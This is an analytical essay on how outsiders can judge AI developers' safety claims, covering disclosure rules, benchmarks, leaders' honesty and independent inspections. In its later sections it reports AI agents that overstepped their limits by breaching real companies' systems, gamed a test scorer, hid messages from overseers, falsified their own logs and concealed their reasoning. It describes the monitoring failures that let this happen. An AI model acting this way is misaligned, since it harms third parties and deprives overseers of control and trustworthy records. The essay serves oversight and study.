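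Critics can also use a system card as evidence. The Midas Project used the one OpenAI published with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 to argue that the company had released the model without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model couldn't do. Gallagher points out that OpenAI also says it has no robust way to measure that ability, which makes its defence hard to check.

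Chinese companies rarely publish safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm found results for only 31, and that just nine had results by launch. The companies may have run tests privately. The total is about 95 models per company, so many were probably minor versions that an American company might not have documented either. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure. But it also found that no major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

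Companies usually publish a model card when they release a model, so outsiders know least about the models that companies use only internally. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed their reasoning during tests. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

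### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured how much companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 the model and its release; and 36 how people use it. The researchers asked companies for reports and gathered the information themselves for six that didn't provide one, including Anthropic.

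The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Part of the latest fall comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But companies also cooperated less. Of those contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but not of its 2025 one. Among companies scored in both years, Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon each lost six or fewer. A harder test alone would probably have lowered scores more evenly.

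IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14. A high score is not strong evidence of a safe project, because few people expect IBM to build AGI first and it earned its points partly on things like water use and pay for data workers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues think the biggest companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a very high one.

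Some individual indicators are more useful than the total. One covers how a company divides its computing power among teams. Disclosing this would help outsiders check a promise like OpenAI's to devote 20% of its computing power to controlling smarter AI. Another covers how much a model's training data overlaps with the tests the company reports. No company adequately disclosed this overlap, so outsiders can't tell how much a good result reflects answers the model had already seen.

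### When a safety score measures ability

Even an honest test result can mislead. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, studied whether popular safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measure anything besides general ability.

They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, and combined the results into one capability score for each model:

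capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled result on one test. Principal component analysis, a standard method, set the weights w so that the combined score captured as much of the difference between models as possible, which was about 71%. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, 0% means there is no relation, and −100% means the order is reversed.

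| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −50% |
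| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of about 82%. A company could therefore raise its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model, then advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", whether or not the company means to mislead. They criticise Google DeepMind for presenting a bias benchmark with a correlation of 77% as a safety measure.

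A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is more truthful whatever the cause, so the improvement is real even if the correlation is high, though the company may not deserve credit for special safety work. Another defence is that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations where its good behaviour doesn't, so alignment needs separate research. Ren and colleagues reply that if this is right, the usual alignment benchmarks don't measure the problem.

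A safety score is more informative when compared with the scores of equally capable models. If similar models average 70 on a test and one scores 85, the extra 15 points are better evidence of safety work than the 85 itself. Progress on sycophancy is also more impressive, because more capable models did worse on it in this study. The models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may have changed, but more capable models still don't always behave better. In September 2026, UK government testers found that GPT-6 Astra launched unrequested cyberattacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

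### What the law requires companies to publish

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, as well as a transparency report for each model they release, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. They must publish material changes to the framework within 30 days. According to the National Law Review, developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those reports go to the state, so the public may learn much less than officials do. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the law for not requiring a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found.

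The European Union's AI Act requires companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. For the most powerful models, they must also assess the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply, and companies that sign it send the office a safety framework and a report on each of these powerful models. They may need to publish only summaries of these documents. Meta refused to sign in 2025, saying the code went beyond the law, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

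A legally required document is weak evidence of a company's motives, because careful and careless companies both have to publish it. It can be better evidence of their practice. Companies must all cover the same topics, which makes them easier to compare, and they risk a penalty if they mislead the public about catastrophic risk or ignore their own framework.

That risk also gives them a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says the framework is much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. She sees this as an attempt to minimise the company's commitments. A careful company's lawyers might also advise a thinner document, since the voluntary policy contains ambitious goals that the company could miss in good faith.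 Either way, outsiders shouldn't assume that the law will enforce the more detailed policy.

The penalty is small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

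## Whether outsiders can read a leader's sincerity and character

Outsiders who can't verify a company's documents often try to judge the people who run it. In October 2026, Sam Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI would put its mission before its share price, and that if the price drops, "then it falls" (Dina 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). The remark doesn't commit him to anything, so readers have to decide whether he means it.

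### How well people detect lies

Most people are barely better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 papers in which 24,483 people attempted it. They were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 strangers, who spoke for less than a minute. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other supposed experts did no better than students when both groups judged the same statements.

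Suppose that 30% of the chief executives who promise caution mean it. If one of them seems sincere to an outsider of average ability, the probability that he is sincere rises to 33%. If he seems insincere, it falls to 26%.

People also make these mistakes in predictable directions. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later found that people believe liars who seem credible more often than truthful speakers who don't. Hartwig and Bond's *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying. That helps chief executives, since few people get to run a large AI company without seeming competent. But speakers who badly want to be believed tend to look deceptive whether or not they are lying, so an honest executive may look dishonest at a hearing.

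The experiments apply only partly to public figures. As Bond and DePaulo point out, the judges had to decide on the spot, couldn't look anything up and didn't know what the speaker stood to gain. The liars were also following researchers' instructions and might normally have refused to lie. Someone judging Altman has more than ten years of his statements, knows a good deal about his incentives and can wait to see what he does. Familiarity with a speaker's manner helps much less. In studies that tested it, judges who had seen the speaker before were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't.

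Outside the laboratory, people usually discover lies after the fact. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, describes earlier research that asked people how they had found out about a lie. 32% had heard from other people and 18% had found physical evidence, while only about 15% had noticed the lie when it was told.

Good questions can help too. Timothy Levine and colleagues gave 33 students a chance to cheat in a quiz for cash, then had an experienced interrogator question them. According to The Psychologist, four students cheated. The interrogator judged all 33 correctly. Someone who believed every student would have been right 29 times, or 88%, so his result is impressive because he caught all four cheats without accusing anyone else. But he knew exactly what the students might have done, an advantage an interviewer lacks when asking a chief executive whether he cares about safety.

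### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Public filings confirm that he owned the fund, but not what he told the board about it. Toner had also co-written *Decoding Intentions*, CSET's study of costly signals, which compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. She said Altman responded to it by lying to other directors to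 get her off the board.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the company's finances. They also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". He could still have misled the board, because a chief executive can do that without obliging the board to dismiss him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't tell which of the directors' complaints the lawyers thought were true.

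The spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave outsiders better evidence, because witnesses testified under oath and lawyers had obtained private records. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, mention hundreds of pages of emails, text messages and meeting notes, and the personal diaries of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a former director, testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". He put the evidence in a 52-page document for the board, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. He also said that Altman had set executives against one another, and that his conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

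The document shows that Sutskever made these accusations before the dismissal, but not that they were true. In an earlier deposition, he said that much of the material had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he hadn't checked some of it with the people involved. Outsiders therefore shouldn't count his account and hers as independent confirmations.

Murati also said in a deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no". Dupré (2026) relays a report of this testimony in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. This allegation bears more directly than the others on the danger of OpenAI's systems, because it concerns a safety check on a real model. An email from the legal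 department could also confirm or refute it. It may have been an honest misunderstanding, though Murati evidently didn't think so.

*There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer put such accusations to Altman, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that when asked whether he was honest, he answered "I believe so" and then changed this to "yes". The research on lie detection gives little reason to trust the impression that this hesitation is revealing. The jury never had to decide whether Altman was honest, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

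Altman's accusers have interests of their own. Musk, Sutskever and Murati all started rival AI companies. But Sutskever still owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion when he testified, so he could lose money by damaging the company. He had also voted to bring Altman back in 2023, but Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger* reports that he was trying to stop the company from being destroyed, so the vote doesn't show that he trusted Altman again.

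Several people who worked closely with Altman, including a director with no rival company, have said that they couldn't rely on what he told them. Their accounts are a good reason for outsiders to discount his assurances when nothing else supports them. They are much weaker evidence about whether he worries about AI, because a person can sincerely fear a technology and still mislead colleagues to get his way.

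Altman testified that Musk had wanted to start with total control of a for-profit OpenAI and had promised to reduce it over time. Altman doubted this because, in his experience with start-ups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company. He could consider how often people in that position keep such a promise without deciding whether Musk was sincere, and outsiders can do the same with Altman.

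### When leaders change their minds

Even a sincere statement can go out of date. In May 2011 Amodei joined a phone call between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, about whether the Singularity Institute's research was useful. Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that the idea of "friendly AI" was so vague that it probably wouldn't apply to what actually happened, according to the transcript Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited. He said there might be no bomb, or that trying to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

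Ten years later Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round. Karnofsky eventually joined the company. Someone who ranked the three by their stated concern in 2011 would have expected Tallinn to devote himself to AI safety, but probably not the other two.

Amodei's reasons were a better guide to his later approach than his conclusion was. He doubted that anyone could plan for advanced AI without knowing what it would look like, and he thought companies such as Google might soon change people's ideas about intelligent systems. Anthropic later justified building powerful models partly by arguing that safety researchers need them to study. His concern seems to have grown, but he still wanted to learn from real systems. A forecaster could have guessed in 2011 that if he ever worked on AI safety, he would run experiments.

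Altman's public concern about AI lessened for a while. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. By December 2024 he said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and matter much less, and that many of the safety concerns people had raised wouldn't arise when it did. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

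Altman then became more worried again. In November 2026 he said it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay he and Brockman published soon afterwards, in which OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

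A forecast based on what Altman said in 2015 would have missed his opposition to licensing, and one based on what he said in early 2025 would have missed his call for limits. He may have changed his mind honestly both times, since hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT by 2025 without a catastrophe, and in 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked another company. But his views also changed with his interests. He grew calmer while OpenAI was raising enormous sums from investors, and more worried after an incident that had brought it investigations and bad publicity. We can't tell from his statements alone which explanation is right. We would learn more if he changed his position when doing so was bad for OpenAI.

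A builder's statements should count for less as they age, because his views may change. If he had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of changing his mind about the danger each year, the chance that he still held his original view after 15 years would be only about one in five.

### Insiders as witnesses

Employees can see whether a leader's private conduct matches what he says in public, but outsiders hear from only some of them. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". That same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed weren't allowed to mention the agreement. So outsiders couldn't conclude that employees who had left earlier were satisfied just because they had said nothing.

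Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to take back shares and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave the company the power to take them back. Executives don't read everything they sign, so this doesn't prove he lied. One former employee, Todor Markov, accused him in a 2025 court filing of lying to staff about the terms, but by then Markov worked at Anthropic.

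OpenAI released its former employees from the promise. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some people leaving the company had signed similar terms and said it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Few people would give up that much to say something they didn't believe, so his refusal is strong evidence of his sincerity. It doesn't show that he was right about the company, since sincere people can misread what they see at work.

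In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter. He wrote that several connected crises put the world in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The letter is evidence of pressure even at a company founded on safety. But Sharma didn't identify a safeguard that Anthropic had skipped, so outsiders can't check his account the way they could check Murati's story about the safety board.

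People who resign in protest aren't a random sample of employees. Suppose two companies have 1,000 employees each. At one, 30 people are seriously alarmed, and ten of them resign and say so. At the other, 200 are alarmed, but fear and legal threats silence all but ten, who resign and speak out. Outsiders see ten protest resignations at each company, though alarm is nearly seven times as common at the second. To tell the companies apart, they would need something like an anonymous survey of all staff, run by a body independent of the companies.

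Employees who stay are no more representative, because people who think a project is reckless are more likely to leave or never join. Many of those who demanded Altman's return in 2023 were about to sell shares in a deal that depended on OpenAI surviving. They may well have admired him, but their letter doesn't show how many would have signed without shares to sell.

California's SB 53 now protects insiders whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. The developers it covers may not punish these employees for reporting a serious danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on more general employment law. The act's protections also don't extend to telling a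 journalist, so officials will probably learn more from insiders, but the public may not.

### How far to trust the judges

Most outsiders don't have time to study all this, so they rely on people who do. Those people have records of their own. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, examined Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky had begun to say that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and some readers were taking his word for it. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky tended to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. These were his main examples:

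| Yudkowsky's view | Garfinkel's objection | What can be said for Yudkowsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999: nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and, by default, wipe out humanity | It didn't arrive | He was about 20, and later disowned his work from before 2003 |
| 2001: his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It didn't | He later wrote at length about what was wrong with his early plans |
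| 2008: a small team with little computing power could build an AI that suddenly transformed the world | Progress has taken huge amounts of computing power and data | In 2017 he claimed support from AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go in days without studying human games |
| Early 2010s: the chance of doom was around 50% | His arguments had important gaps | A weak argument can still have a true conclusion |
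| 2016: theorems about consistent choice help show that advanced AI will be dangerous | Later analysis found that they imply little about real systems | Researchers still disagree about this |

Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account. He concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

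But Garfinkel himself called these examples of failed predictions "cherry-picked", said that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better, and put the chance that he would want to correct something in the post at about 50%. Five bad predictions would be a terrible record out of seven but might be a good one out of 50. Nobody has compiled a full list of Yudkowsky's predictions, or a comparable list for his critics. A list of his mistaken predictions also leaves out that he was warning about misaligned AI roughly a decade before Altman publicly called it a threat to humanity.

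Forecasts that two people make about the same event are fairer evidence. In early 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, recorded how likely they thought it was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano said 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. An outsider who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right should then have raised the probability of Yudkowsky's to

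0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) ≈ 67%.

That is a modest gain from one question, and both men had thought the result unlikely. It would take many such questions to show who was the better forecaster.

Being right about technology also doesn't make someone a good judge of people. To test that judgment, we would need dated predictions about what particular builders would do, such as delay a release or drop a pledge, and hardly anyone has published enough of these to score. Assessors tend to know the people they are judging. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then led, gave OpenAI $30 million, and he joined OpenAI's board to help steer it towards safety. He disclosed at the time that he shared a house with Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. Knowing a builder personally can make an assessor better informed, but it also makes an unwelcome conclusion harder to reach.

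Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. She had a vote, a legal right to information and regular contact with Altman, and it still took her two years to decide that she couldn't trust him.

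## What inspections and incidents have revealed

If somebody could check what Altman says, outsiders wouldn't have to decide whether he is honest. On this view, a builder's character and concern about danger matter only where nobody can verify its claims, so outsiders should focus on inspection. OpenAI and Anthropic both let inspectors in during 2026, partly because their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

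### Claims that other people can check

Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of colleagues argued for this approach in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough for other people to find evidence for or against them. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to qualify, but "our agents cannot reach the internet during tests" is precise enough. Brundage and colleagues described three kinds of mechanism for checking such claims:

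| Kind | Examples | A claim it could help to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutional | Outside audits, teams that attack a system to find its faults, rewards for reporting faults, shared records of incidents | "Independent experts found no serious fault" |
| Software | Logs of what a system did, tools for understanding how it reached a decision | "The model never left its test environment" |
| Hardware | Secure chips, precise measurement of computing power | "We spent a fifth of our computing power on safety" |

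Brundage and colleagues cautioned that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development, and that laws and their enforcement matter greatly. A company also chooses which claims to make. It could invite auditors to confirm that it encrypts customers' data, yet make no checkable claim about whether its agents stay within their instructions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. It had left off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave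 one another messages, reached the internet and looked for ways to pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert about its internal systems on 19 July started an investigation, which connected the alert to the attack on 20 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It disclosed the connection quickly, but discovered it a week after the attack had ended.

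OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff repaired it and the tests resumed on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't realise that agents had been communicating, or why that mattered. OpenAI also had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

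If an inspector had asked OpenAI's leaders in June whether its agents were isolated, the leaders might well have given a sincere but wrong answer. Some employees had seen evidence that the agents weren't isolated, but the company hadn't put that evidence together.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests. A mistake in the set-up left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

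Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer told the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
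| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Three Claude models enter three organisations | April at the earliest | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters third-party systems | January | Anthropic, in August | September |

Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real.

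Anthropic later withdrew much of this. Its researchers had restarted the models at various points in the recorded runs, sometimes changing the evidence the models saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model usually continued its attack in the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It admits that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

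Anthropic seems more honest for having made this correction, but its models look worse. An outsider who had read only the July account would have been too optimistic about the models, even though Anthropic probably believed what it wrote. Its tests before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe either.

### Whether stated concern predicted anything

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were founded partly because of the dangers of AI, yet agents attacked strangers during tests at both companies. Anthropic didn't notice its first incident for about seven months. Concern about the dangers evidently didn't guarantee that anyone would read the logs soon after a test or check whether it was cut off from the internet.

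It's harder to say whether less concerned companies would have done worse, because a company that hasn't searched its records can't report what is in them. Anthropic's incidents became known only because it searched its own. The two organisations it managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Testing can also make a company look worse because it creates opportunities for accidents. All the incidents in the table happened during tests of hacking ability. A developer that never ran such tests would have avoided these accidents but released its models without knowing how well they could hack.

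Suppose two companies have had ten incidents each. One finds eight and publishes them all, while the other finds two and publishes one. The second company appears eight times as safe. To correct for this, outsiders need to know how much each company examined. Anthropic's figures for July show incidents in about one run in 23,500. That rate is more useful than just a count of three incidents, though it would differ in tests with a different set-up.

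Stated concern may be a better guide to how a company responds to an incident. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, although no victim had complained, and published results that damaged its reputation. That is fairly good evidence of care, because it could have decided not to look. But it knew that an outsider might discover the intrusions first, which would have been worse. OpenAI had less choice, since Hugging Face had already gone public and Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

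### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to investigate how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

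On the first two visits, the inspectors worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. They also questioned nine researchers in some depth.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most already had the answers they needed, but wrongly expected the scorer to reject them for having cheated. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for cheating.

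OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August, and neither METR nor Redwood had seen it beforehand. It covers several matters they hadn't investigated, including the missed warnings and an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it.

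The two accounts differ in emphasis. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online as a main cause of the incident, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared more about the scorer. OpenAI's account quotes several agents that refused to take part because the attack was unethical, but doesn't show how unusual they were. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that more than 90% quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

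METR had set out in July what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, as The Decoder reported. Its access at OpenAI fell well short of this:

| What METR says investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents. OpenAI had locked away the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
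| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage the agents did, whether OpenAI had investigated properly, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. These are among the things someone judging OpenAI would most want to know. The inspection established a good deal about the agents' conduct but very little about the company's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) had to rely on OpenAI's own report for its account of the missed warnings.

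OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from cases they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but disclose that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. Inspectors will always have this worry if they need a company's invitation.

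Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read, even though that model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and the team couldn't rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained actions that agents had falsified. All the falsifications the team found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful one would have been harder to find. Brundage and colleagues had hoped that logs would let people check what an AI system did, but these systems were learning to alter their own logs.

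### Who chooses the inspector

There are several ways to check a company from outside besides one-off investigations like METR's. They differ in who picks the inspector and whether anyone can act on a bad result.

| Form | Who chooses the inspector | What the inspector may see | Who can act on the findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid evaluator | The company | Whatever the contract allows | The company |
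| Government institute, such as the UK's | The government, though the company decides whether to give access | Mostly models, sometimes before release | The company |
| Embedded evaluator | The company | Unreleased models, internal records and staff, within agreed limits | The company, though the evaluator may publish |
| EU AI Office | The office, which may appoint outside experts | Documents, the model and its source code | The EU, which can impose fines or have a model withdrawn |
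| White House accord | The company | The company decides | The company |

Evaluators have a reason to please the companies that pay them. Anthropic is directly paying its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do honest work, but it could lose more than one contract by displeasing Anthropic.

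The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't depend on AI companies for money, but it relies on them for early access to models because no British law requires them to provide it. It also can't stop a release. Its tests can go wrong too. It reported an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to assess that incident separately from the other four.

Evaluators embedded in a company see the most. Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. SecureBio,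 a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs its permission to publish the results.

Altman had promised to match Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that this isn't the employee-level access Altman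 had pledged.

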